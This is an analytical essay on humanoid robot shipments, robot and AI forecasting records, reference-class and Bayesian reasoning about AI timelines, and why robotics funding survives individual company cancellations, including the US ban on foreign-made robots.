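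Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter, the most in any quarter so far, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint Research forecast in August that the year's total would exceed 50,000. By Counterpoint's count, makers need to ship only about 12,000 more in the last quarter to reach that number.

### What the robots are for

Forecasters predicted the number of robots better than the work the robots would do. Goldman Sachs expected almost all humanoid robots in 2030 to do industrial work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of the robots in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%, so factories and warehouses received about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots.

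TechNode (2026) reports a much higher share, with more than 70% of shipments going to industrial and commercial uses. "Commercial" can include robots rented out to dance at shopping centers, so the two figures may cover many of the same robots.

Robots bought to produce training data count as real sales, but the buyers are often other robot developers or data centers serving them. This demand depends on the belief that robots will later do useful work, and it could fall quickly if investors stop believing that. Demand from research customers may be steadier, as it was for Aldebaran's NAO over 17 years.

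Theme parks, shops and public venues produced most of the growth in the third quarter. According to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), UBTECH's share of the market jumped from 4.4% in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter, thanks to a new line of lifelike robots that interact with visitors. That is about 3,200 robots in three months, compared with about 1,000 in the previous six. UBTECH is known for its factory robots, but its best-selling period so far therefore owed a lot to entertainment.

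AgiBot may have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks in China by the end of 2026. Most park visitors are new each day, unlike the residents of nursing homes that used Pepper, but the parks' managers still have to decide whether to renew once the robots no longer attract visitors. Nobody has published renewal rates for this generation of humanoids.

In early 2026, Counterpoint Research forecast that 100,000 humanoids would be in use worldwide by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and car making taking 72% of that year's installations (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The 16,000 installations of 2025 and the 38,000 shipments of the next nine months already add up to 54,000, and at the latest quarterly pace the total would pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027. The 72% share looks much less likely, since the closest categories made up 18% in the first half of 2026. Ethan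 Qi, an associate director at the firm, said in December that industrial use was still mostly trials and that he expected a more noticeable expansion in the first half of 2027.

Both errors could come from forecasters' assumption that companies would buy humanoids in large numbers once the robots could do a worker's job. Small humanoids that can dance or collect data arrived sooner, cost less, and don't need hands that last a year on an assembly line.

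### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded Roomba vacuum cleaner maker iRobot, is one of the best-known sceptics about humanoids. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions on his blog, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. He uses "no earlier than" for the first year something could happen and "by" for the year he expects it to have happened. When a date passes, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

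| Brooks's 2018 prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | No earlier than 2025 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2026 |
| Robot that gives older people several kinds of physical help, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 |
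| Affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2035 |

Brooks has judged most of his predictions that have come due to be accurate, and some too optimistic because the technology took even longer than he expected. At the start of 2026 he predicted that robot hands in real use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. He also predicted that walking humanoids would stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers found a new mechanical design.

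Brooks's method is more open than any company's, but his scoring favours sceptics. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if nothing happens, so anyone who picks distant dates will look right for years. He also grades himself, and has a commercial interest in the question as a co-founder of Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. His prediction about hands is the most informative because it gives both an earliest and a latest date, so it could be wrong in either direction.

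Brooks's prediction also conflicts with Musk's schedule. If Tesla sells a robot with a reliable, dexterous hand at the end of 2027, Brooks will have been too pessimistic by more than two years. Laboratory results have moved quickly in Musk's favor, with GPT-6.2 Astra tying a knot and Nvidia's robot inserting cables 94% of the time. But Brooks's prediction is about a "generally available" hand, meaning one that customers can buy, and Tesla's engineers still describe the hand as one of their hardest hardware problems.

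Brooks also predicted in 2025 that within 15 years many robots sold as humanoids would have wheels and simple grippers. This has partly come true. Counterpoint Research ranks Galbot among the five biggest humanoid makers of the first half of 2026, and Galbot's new model for heavy industrial loads has two arms and a wheeled base. Legged robots still sell well. Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the same six months, mostly its two-legged G1.

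### What makes a promise checkable

To check a promise about robots, an outsider needs to know the date, what the robots will do, where they will do it, how many there will be, how much help they will get from people, and who will pay for them.

| Promise | Task | Place | Number | Autonomy | Paying customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2024 post | "Useful" | Not stated | "High production" | Not stated | Other companies |
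| Xiaomi, March 2026 | Not stated | Its own plants | "Large numbers" | Not stated | None needed |
| Figure, 2025 | Not stated | Its own robot factory | 100,000 a year, as capacity | Not stated | Not stated |
| 1X, October 2025 | Household chores | US homes | Not stated | A remote worker can take over | Households, at about $20,000 |
| Hyundai, 2026 | Sequencing parts, then assembly | Plant in Georgia | 30,000 a year | Not stated | Mostly Hyundai |

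"Useful" can mean almost anything, but it was easy to judge in BMW's trial because the robot had a specific task, which was to load three metal parts in 37 seconds.

A promise should name a site that the robot maker does not control, because a maker can prepare its own site in advance, as Honda did by setting up sensors that ASIMO relied on.

Robot counts can refer to capacity, production, shipments or sales, which are all different. Tesla could build 20,000 robots for its academy without selling any, and a company can announce a line for 100,000 robots and build 300. Even a precise number needs a task and a date. Infox.ru, for example, mentions a plan by Toyota to put 400,000 humanoids in its plants around the world, but does not explain what they would do or by what year all of them would be working.

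Guests at Tesla's 2024 event could not easily tell how autonomous the robots were. The most useful measure of autonomy is how often a person has to step in during a shift. Figure did not publish that number for its BMW trial.

A paying customer outside the company has no reason to tolerate a slow robot just to support its maker's plans. A renewed contract is better evidence that a robot is useful than a first order, as SoftBank learned with Pepper.

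A checkable version of Musk's promise might read: "By 31 December 2027, a company independent of Tesla will have paid for 100 Optimus robots and used them to sort parts in its own factory for three months, with less than one human intervention per robot per shift." The number of robots and the limit on interventions are only examples. To keep this promise, Tesla would have to deliver the robots by the end of September 2027, about three months earlier than it now plans.

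## What robot delays say about AI forecasts

Late and cancelled robots are a good reason to distrust the dates that company leaders announce for powerful AI. Elon Musk, for example, has repeatedly postponed Tesla's humanoid robot, and he also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Records like his lead many people to conclude that companies' promises of powerful AI by certain dates are probably hype. But robot delays are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, because forecasters outside the companies have recently expected too little of AI.

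### The case for doubting AI dates

Rodney Brooks thinks people make the same mistake about robots and language models when they see a new result and expect the economy to change as fast as the hype builds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, but hype about it can build within months. He says deployment at scale takes decades, even for software, and a technology needs more than 50 years of wide use to reshape an economy.

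AI companies and robot makers also have the same reason to promise early dates. Both need to attract investors and staff before they have a finished product. A near date helps with that, and missing it usually does them little harm. Some people make both kinds of promise. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips for AI and for robots. In January he claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability in 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Xiaomi's humanoid has since managed about 30% of human speed on jobs longer than a minute.

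The record of famous AI predictions looks just as bad. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent. Five had come due by September, and only one of them, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, had come true. The four misses included Musk's prediction and one by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

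Five predictions is a tiny sample, and the website chooses predictions because they are attention-grabbing. One of the misses was fairly close. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026.

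Demonstrations can mislead people about AI much as ASIMO's stage shows misled people about robots. According to *Media Monitor*, today's most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything outside their training data. An AI system that scores well on an exam can have a similar weakness. Binder expects AI to transform the economy, but his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

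It can take decades to get from a working prototype to reliable use. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Google's Waymo cars in 2012. In 2026 Waymo has permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, and people still help them remotely when they get stuck. Fortune (2025) reported that even at an industry conference that December, many people doubted that truly humanlike robots would spread soon.

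### Choosing the right past cases

Forecasters have a standard way to use a record like this, called reference-class forecasting. They pick a set of similar past cases, find out how those usually ended, and start from that result, adjusting it only for good reasons. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the basic idea, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later developed it into a method for estimating the cost of railways and bridges. Planners who reason only from the details of their own project take what Kahneman called the inside view, and they tend to be too optimistic.

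*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses both methods to estimate how many humanoids the world could build each year by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Its past cases are products for which demand had jumped, such as American fighter planes in the Second World War, whose annual production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, which gave an estimate of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

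The inside view, based on the details of making humanoids, gave an estimate of 5 to 10 million, with more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, and the world makes only enough precision gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year. This estimate was lower than the one based on wartime production, probably because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

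The past cases a forecaster chooses can determine the forecast. For a robot company's delivery date, the obvious comparison is other robot companies' dates, and SoftBank's and Tesla's records suggest multiplying the promised wait by roughly 1.4 to 2.2. For a forecast about AI doing mathematics or writing software, the closest comparison is earlier forecasts about AI doing those tasks, and cancelled humanoid programs are a more distant one.

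Robot sceptics can be wrong too. State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the AI industry, had predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off. In *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, it explains that it thought makers would struggle to find customers who needed the robots. It may still be right about customers, but investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025.

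### Why AI software moved faster than robots

Engineers can test software much faster than they can test robots. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tries, they need to see about 30,000 tries in a row without a failure. At the 84-second pace of BMW's trial, one robot would need 700 hours, or 14 weeks of ten-hour shifts. If a program takes one second per try, a thousand computers can finish the same test in 30 seconds. Whenever engineers change the robot's hand, they have to start the 14-week test again.

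The same difference shows up within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares ordinary software tasks with ones whose results are easy to check. It reports that AI can now complete easy-to-check tasks about 20 times longer than the ordinary ones it can handle, against an expected gap of about four times. When results are easy to check, developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts, and the model can find and fix its own mistakes. AI may therefore improve more slowly at work that is hard to check, such as advising a company on strategy, even when no robot is involved.

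Developers can also copy a finished program to any number of computers, while every robot needs its own motors and gears. Robot data is scarce, and the speed of future progress in robotics depends partly on high-quality training data, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). Failure is also more dangerous for a robot than for a program taking a test, because a falling robot can injure someone.

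Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this pattern in 1988. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, while the perception and movement of a one-year-old were very hard to reproduce. This became known as Moravec's paradox, because people find intelligence tests harder than seeing and moving. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made people so good at both that they do not notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard, although it may need less computation.

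Scarce data is another explanation. If robots lag mainly because data and testing are expensive, they could catch up quickly once those become cheap, whereas if Moravec was right about the cause, engineers have to reproduce a very large amount of built-in skill. GPT-6 Astra's success at controlling robot arms is some evidence for the data explanation, but its failure with plugs fits either explanation.

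Someone who accepts the paradox should expect robots to lag whether AI progress is fast or slow, so robot delays are weak evidence about which is happening.

A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is a small test of the idea. It asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 answered. The researchers' median estimates were about 2022 for folding laundry and about 2026 for writing high-school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* noted that AI could write the essays soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when robots still couldn't fold laundry. The article judged the forecasts about right overall, so the researchers' errors on different kinds of task had roughly cancelled out.

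### How AI forecasts have turned out

The best historical evidence for distrusting AI forecasts is a 2012 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were writing, so their predictions contain little information about when it will arrive.

Since then, the forecast dates have moved closer much faster than time has passed. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier, so the wait until the forecast date shrank by 14 years in one year. By comparison, the wait until Tesla's date for selling Optimus to other companies shrank by seven months in 31 months.

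The 2023 survey also shows how unreliable such dates are. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was a 50% chance by 2116. That was 69 years later than the answer for tasks, though the two should have been close because an occupation consists largely of tasks. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, since the question was about what would be feasible. Respondents may have thought more about hands-on work when asked about occupations, but the survey cannot confirm that.

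Recent forecasts of specific AI results have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. This table gives some of his examples.

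| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
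| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 |

The most striking estimate is in the last row. The researchers gave it in December 2024, and 21 months later OpenAI published its AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on a newer forecasting panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

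Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might match people at most work by 2030, so he had a reason to welcome this result, but other evidence supports him. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament and found that participants had also underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a milder picture. The median forecaster expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

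Company leaders were the exception. Todd calls them slightly too optimistic, and estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. That is a slippage factor of 1 to 3, about the same as Tesla's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded *AI 2027*, their own detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They found progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75%, which lowers the slippage factor from 1.5 to 1.3.

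So people who promised or described very fast AI progress were proportionally about as late as robot makers. But their dates were only months or a few years away, so even when results took three times as long as they predicted, they were less wrong than experts who expected the same results decades later. None of the results in the table required a robot, so this may not hold for physical work.

### The update in numbers

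Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The important number is how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

For illustration, suppose someone thinks slow and fast AI progress are equally likely. They judge that the humanoid cancellations, taken together, had a 90% chance of happening if progress is slow and an 80% chance if it is fast. The cancellations are then 1.125 times as likely under slow progress, which raises the person's belief in slow progress from 50% to 53%.

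| Belief | Before | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance of the evidence if false | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow (evidence: all the cancellations) | 50% | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The same, for someone more sceptical | 50% | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| AI progress is slow (evidence: OpenAI's 2026 decision alone) | 50% | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Company robot dates are reliable (evidence: late robots) | 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

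The belief would change more if cancellations were much less likely under fast AI progress. If their probability in that case were 40% instead of 80%, the belief would rise to 69%. But fast progress in language models probably would not have saved most of these robots. Sony would still have reviewed its product lines in 2005, and Honda would still have worried about ASIMO falling on a child. Most of Pepper's customers had decided not to renew by 2018.

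Applying the first ratio separately to each of the nine programs in the opening table would also be a mistake, because the 90% and 80% already cover the whole record. Doing so would raise the belief to 74%. The programs are also not nine independent tests, since Sony ended AIBO and QRIO on the same day for the same reasons.

One cancellation may even be evidence of fast progress. OpenAI moved its robot researchers into its main research group after a general-purpose model controlled robots well. If that decision was twice as likely under fast AI progress as under slow progress, someone who gave slow progress a 50% chance would lower it to 33%.

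Robot delays are much stronger evidence about companies' robot dates than about AI forecasts. If a record this poor had a 20% chance of occurring when the dates are reliable and an 80% chance when they are not, someone who was 50% confident in the dates would become 20% confident after seeing it.

Some of that distrust should carry over to AI companies' dates. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that those dates are exactly as reliable as robot dates, which they trust at 20%, and would otherwise keep their trust in AI dates at 50%. Their trust in AI dates then falls to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%. They should then look at how AI companies' own dates have turned out, which is more direct evidence.

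### Which AI forecasts need robots

The most alarming recent forecast does not depend on robots. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

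Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, roughly 2 raised to the power 0.8. If AI speeds up AI research and the better AI speeds it up further, progress can accelerate without any machine handling a physical object.

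There are reasons to doubt this forecast that don't involve robots. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November 2026, and forecasters whose model failed so recently should be wary of its repaired version. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* took a similar forecast from Anthropic, defined it precisely enough to test, and judged it unlikely to come true. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people remain sceptical, although the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a risk that AI could take control within a year.

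Brooks's point that deployment is slow is the sceptics' best argument. Even if a company automated its research in 2027, most offices could look much the same for years. Todd, who is not a sceptic, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, so customers are adopting AI software faster than we would expect from Brooks's history of Unix and Linux.

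Forecasts about the whole economy depend much more on robots. Binder makes the believers' best case. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job must already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it can also operate machines. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and amputees manage many tasks with a simple two-fingered hook, so he thinks robots have adequate hardware but lack good control. Using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

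By Binder's cost estimate, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. The evidence from car factories matters because the robot has to last that long to recover its price. Tesla is still trying to make sure that Optimus lasts more than a month, and a robot working at half a person's speed would need 2,000 hours. But industrial arms like Geely's run far longer between failures and cost much less than a humanoid. Binder expects many robots to look nothing like people, and his argument is much stronger for an arm with a simple tool than for a humanoid with delicate fingers.

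Even he estimates that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double after AI became capable of all cognitive work. In their estimate of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, without superhuman AI or robots building robots. Better AI could shorten the design work, but people or machines would still have to build the factories and make the gears.

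| Forecast | Date | Needs capable robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Likely in 2027 | No |
| AI able to automate all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task (2023 survey) | 50% chance by 2047 | Yes |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation (2023 survey) | 50% chance by 2116 | Yes |
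| 5 to 10 million humanoids built a year (Denain and Rivière) | End of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 | Yes |
| Physical output doubling about every year (Binder) | Some years after AI can do all cognitive work | Yes |

Forecasts about robots themselves vary widely. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in August that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development goes slowly, according to International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade* (2026). Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Brooks expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. These forecasts could all be right, because a cheap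 robot can learn new tasks and still do them clumsily.

How soon robots replace manual workers may depend as much on the number of robots as on their skill. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* pointed out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. If each robot replaced one worker, that would take roughly a year of the world's humanoid production at the rate Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. Even if AI could do all office work by the end of 2027, people would therefore still hold most manual jobs for several years.

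## Which robot and AI spending survives a cut

Forecasts of fast AI progress assume continued funding. Large companies have repeatedly stopped funding humanoid robots, but investors as a group put far more money into humanoids over the same years. Cancellations by individual companies therefore don't by themselves show that funding for a whole field, including AI, is fragile.

### Companies left while the money grew

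The American venture capital firm F-Prime totals the money raised each year by startups that build humanoids or AI models for robots. Its *State of Robotics* (2026) covers the Americas, Europe and Israel, but not China. The table shows these totals next to the robot programs that ended or shrank.

| Year | Endings and cutbacks | Raised by humanoid and robot-AI startups |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Reporters learned that SoftBank had halted Pepper production | $0.1 billion |
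| 2022 | SoftBank sold the former Aldebaran | $0.2 billion |
| 2023 | Alphabet closed Everyday Robots | $0.3 billion |
| 2024 | Aldebaran's new owner stopped funding it | $2.0 billion |
| 2025 | Aldebaran became insolvent | $6.1 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI reassigned its robot team; Sony announced the end of Japanese aibo sales; Chinese carmakers reportedly withdrew trials | Nearly $12 billion by late November (Dealroom's count) |

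The last figure comes from the data company Dealroom, as reported in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dealroom may define the industry differently from F-Prime, but by its count the 2026 total was already more than double the 2025 record.

Total robotics funding has grown even faster this year. F-Prime counted $50.7 billion by the end of September, compared with $22.1 billion in all of 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*). Much of that has nothing to do with humanoids, including the $16 billion that the robotaxi company Waymo raised in a single round.

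The field kept growing partly because people and technology outlasted the programs. Hyundai took over Boston Dynamics, Google DeepMind kept the work of Everyday Robots, and Maxvision bought Pepper. It also kept growing because the money now comes from different people. Honda and Sony paid for robots out of profits from cars and televisions, while startups rely on investors who expect most of their investments to fail.

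State of AI wrongly predicted that humanoid funding would trail off. It explains that investors were betting that robots could become a huge business and did not wait for evidence of customers. Figure, the main example, raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier.

Investors could justify that price if they thought Figure had a 10% chance of becoming worth $390 billion, since 10% of that is $39 billion. But this makes the funding fragile, because lowering the estimate to 5% would halve the company's value even if nothing inside the company had changed.

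### Startups that closed anyway

Robotics companies can fail even when the field is well funded. Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded, raised about $150 million and built Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, but closed in 2018 after a planned sale fell through. K-Scale Labs, a Californian startup developing a low-cost humanoid, closed in late 2025 after raising only a few million dollars, in a record year for humanoid funding.

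The new money in robotics went to a few companies. By F-Prime's count, 29 rounds of more than $150 million supplied about two thirds of all robotics funding in 2025, and funding for early and middle-sized rounds had been flat for five years. F-Prime also lists 12 robotics companies that shut down or failed that year, including the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Seven were private and had together raised at least $955 million. None of the descriptions in the list mentions a humanoid, and several of the companies made farm machines.

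### Why a whole field rarely quits at once

Sony, Honda and SoftBank ended their robots in different years and mostly for their own reasons. Companies that decide independently are unlikely to quit together. For example, if ten companies each had an independent 15% chance of quitting in a given year, the chance that at least eight would quit that year would be about 1 in 115,000.

Now suppose that in 5% of years something hits all ten companies, and each then has an 80% chance of quitting. The chance that at least eight quit together rises to about 3.4%, or 1 in 30. That is thousands of times higher than before, even though each company is only slightly more likely to quit.

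The danger to a field comes mostly from risks its members share, and humanoid startups all depend on investors' optimism about AI. Global venture funding in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025, and the money was highly concentrated in AI, according to *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* (Liao, 2026). If investors lost faith in AI, robot makers would probably lose funding in the same year as companies that make language models.

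### What made a program easy to cut

Five features recur in the programs that ended. The judgments in the table are rough, especially the ones about publicity.

| Program | Little or no revenue | Small part of the budget | Mainly publicity | Cheaper route to the same goal | No rival forcing the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRIO | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIBO | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
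| ASIMO | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes: single-purpose machines | No |
| Pepper | No, but few renewals | Yes | Partly | Yes: websites and cleaning robots | Yes |
| Everyday Robots | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: other companies' robots | No |
| OpenAI's first team | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Yes: language models | Unclear |
| OpenAI's second team | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes: GPT-6 Astra | No |

Lack of revenue, the most obvious feature of the cancelled programs, does little to explain when companies cancelled them. Honda kept developing ASIMO for 18 years after its debut without selling one.

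Honda's robot program cost little enough that Honda could fund it for decades and then end it without hurting the company. Programs of this size are safe until someone reviews the product lines, as Howard Stringer did at Sony in 2005.

The best predictor of what a company does after a cut is probably whether it has a cheaper way to pursue the same goal. Honda moved its researchers to avatar robots and driving, Alphabet put its findings into models for other companies' machines, and OpenAI handed robot control to its main model. Each company gave up a machine or a team but kept its goal. Sony is the exception, because its 2006 decision ended its pursuit of a home robot for more than a decade.

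Competition did not save any of the programs in the table. A rival forces a company to keep spending only when the company could lose customers to it, and Honda had almost no robot customers to lose when Boston Dynamics' Atlas outshone ASIMO.

All seven programs in the table ended, so it cannot show how often programs with the same features continue. Tesla, for example, reports no separate revenue from Optimus but is spending more on it.

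### Companies that raised their stake

Tesla made the most expensive commitment. At the start of 2026, Musk announced that Tesla would phase out the Model S and Model X and turn their production lines in Fremont into an Optimus factory. Sony could end QRIO without affecting its television business, but if Tesla cancelled Optimus, it would have to rebuild the car lines or leave the space empty.

Tesla is also paying for its robots in a weak year for its cars. In the third quarter it spent $2.76 billion on research, nearly four times its operating profit of $718 million, according to 易. Its capital spending more than doubled from a year earlier, to $4.73 billion. Tesla then lowered its planned capital spending for 2026 from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion. It didn't say which projects would get less, so Optimus may have escaped the reduction entirely.

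The robotics unit of the Chinese carmaker XPeng raised more than $900 million from outside investors, including the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba, at a valuation above $6.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Chinese NEV makers charge into robotics as new growth frontier* (2026). At those figures, the outsiders own roughly a seventh of the unit. They can share its losses, and would presumably object if XPeng closed it to save money. XPeng began trial production of its humanoid in July and wants capacity for more than 1,000 robots a month by the end of the year.

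Its rival Nio instead promised to "invest rather than build", and backed a startup founded by the head of its self-driving team. A minority investment like this costs less, and Nio can abandon it without closing a factory or laying anyone off.

Hyundai's larger stake in Boston Dynamics is weaker evidence of confidence than it appears. SoftBank triggered the purchase by using a put option, a contractual right to make the other shareholders buy its 9.65%, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*. SoftBank therefore chose the timing, and it was willing to sell at a price that valued the company at about a sixth of the 30 trillion won market value Lee reports.

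The money Hyundai's chairman, Euisun Chung, has personally put into Boston Dynamics is better evidence. He would pay 120 billion won to raise his stake from 22.6% to 25%. He had already invested 238.9 billion won in 2021 and joined several later rounds, while the company lost about $1.3 billion in five years. An executive with that much invested has a reason to defend a program when others want to cut it, which could keep it going through a bad year whether or not it is worth continuing.

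### Governments as funders and gatekeepers

A government can keep a field going after companies lose interest. China's latest five-year plan makes "embodied intelligence", meaning AI with a physical body, a priority future industry. A research center under the State Council, China's cabinet, expects the market to reach 400 billion yuan ($56.5 billion) in 2030 and more than 1 trillion yuan in 2035. The center advises the government that is promoting the industry, so its forecast reflects ambition at least as much as expected demand.

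China's planning agency is also preparing to reduce the number of humanoid robot makers. It has warned about a glut of similar robots and is writing industry standards and rules on how companies enter and leave the market. Many Chinese makers could therefore close over the next few years while national spending continues to rise.

In the United States, government demand has mostly supported machines other than humanoids. Startups making defense robots raised $6.3 billion in 2025, slightly more than F-Prime's total for humanoids and robot AI, and more than six times what they raised in 2023. F-Prime attributes the growth to government demand.

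The United States has used its power as a gatekeeper more directly. On 28 July 2026 its communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), put foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and four-legged robots, on its "Covered List" of equipment that threatens national security. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them in the country, and new models on the list cannot get it. The FCC (2026) described the limits of the ban:

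- It covers robots from every foreign country, although China makes most of them.
- Models that the FCC has already approved can stay on sale, and owners can keep using their robots.
- It does not restrict purchases by the federal government.
- The Department of War can exempt a robot after finding that it poses no unacceptable risk.

Security officials' two main reasons were that foreign robots could collect data on Americans or let an attacker control them remotely, and that relying on them would leave the economy vulnerable to a cut in supply. The law lets the FCC change the list only when national security agencies tell it to.

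The ban shields American makers from future competition with cheaper Chinese robots. In *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li expected this to protect them on price without materially slowing China's development. China has a large home market and can export elsewhere. Protection gives American investors a reason to stay, but it also removes competition that might have forced American companies to improve.

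The ban could also cover robots that nobody considers a threat. Sony's existing aibo can stay on the American market, but Sony might need an exemption to sell a Japanese-made successor there, because it would be a four-legged mobile robot from a foreign factory.
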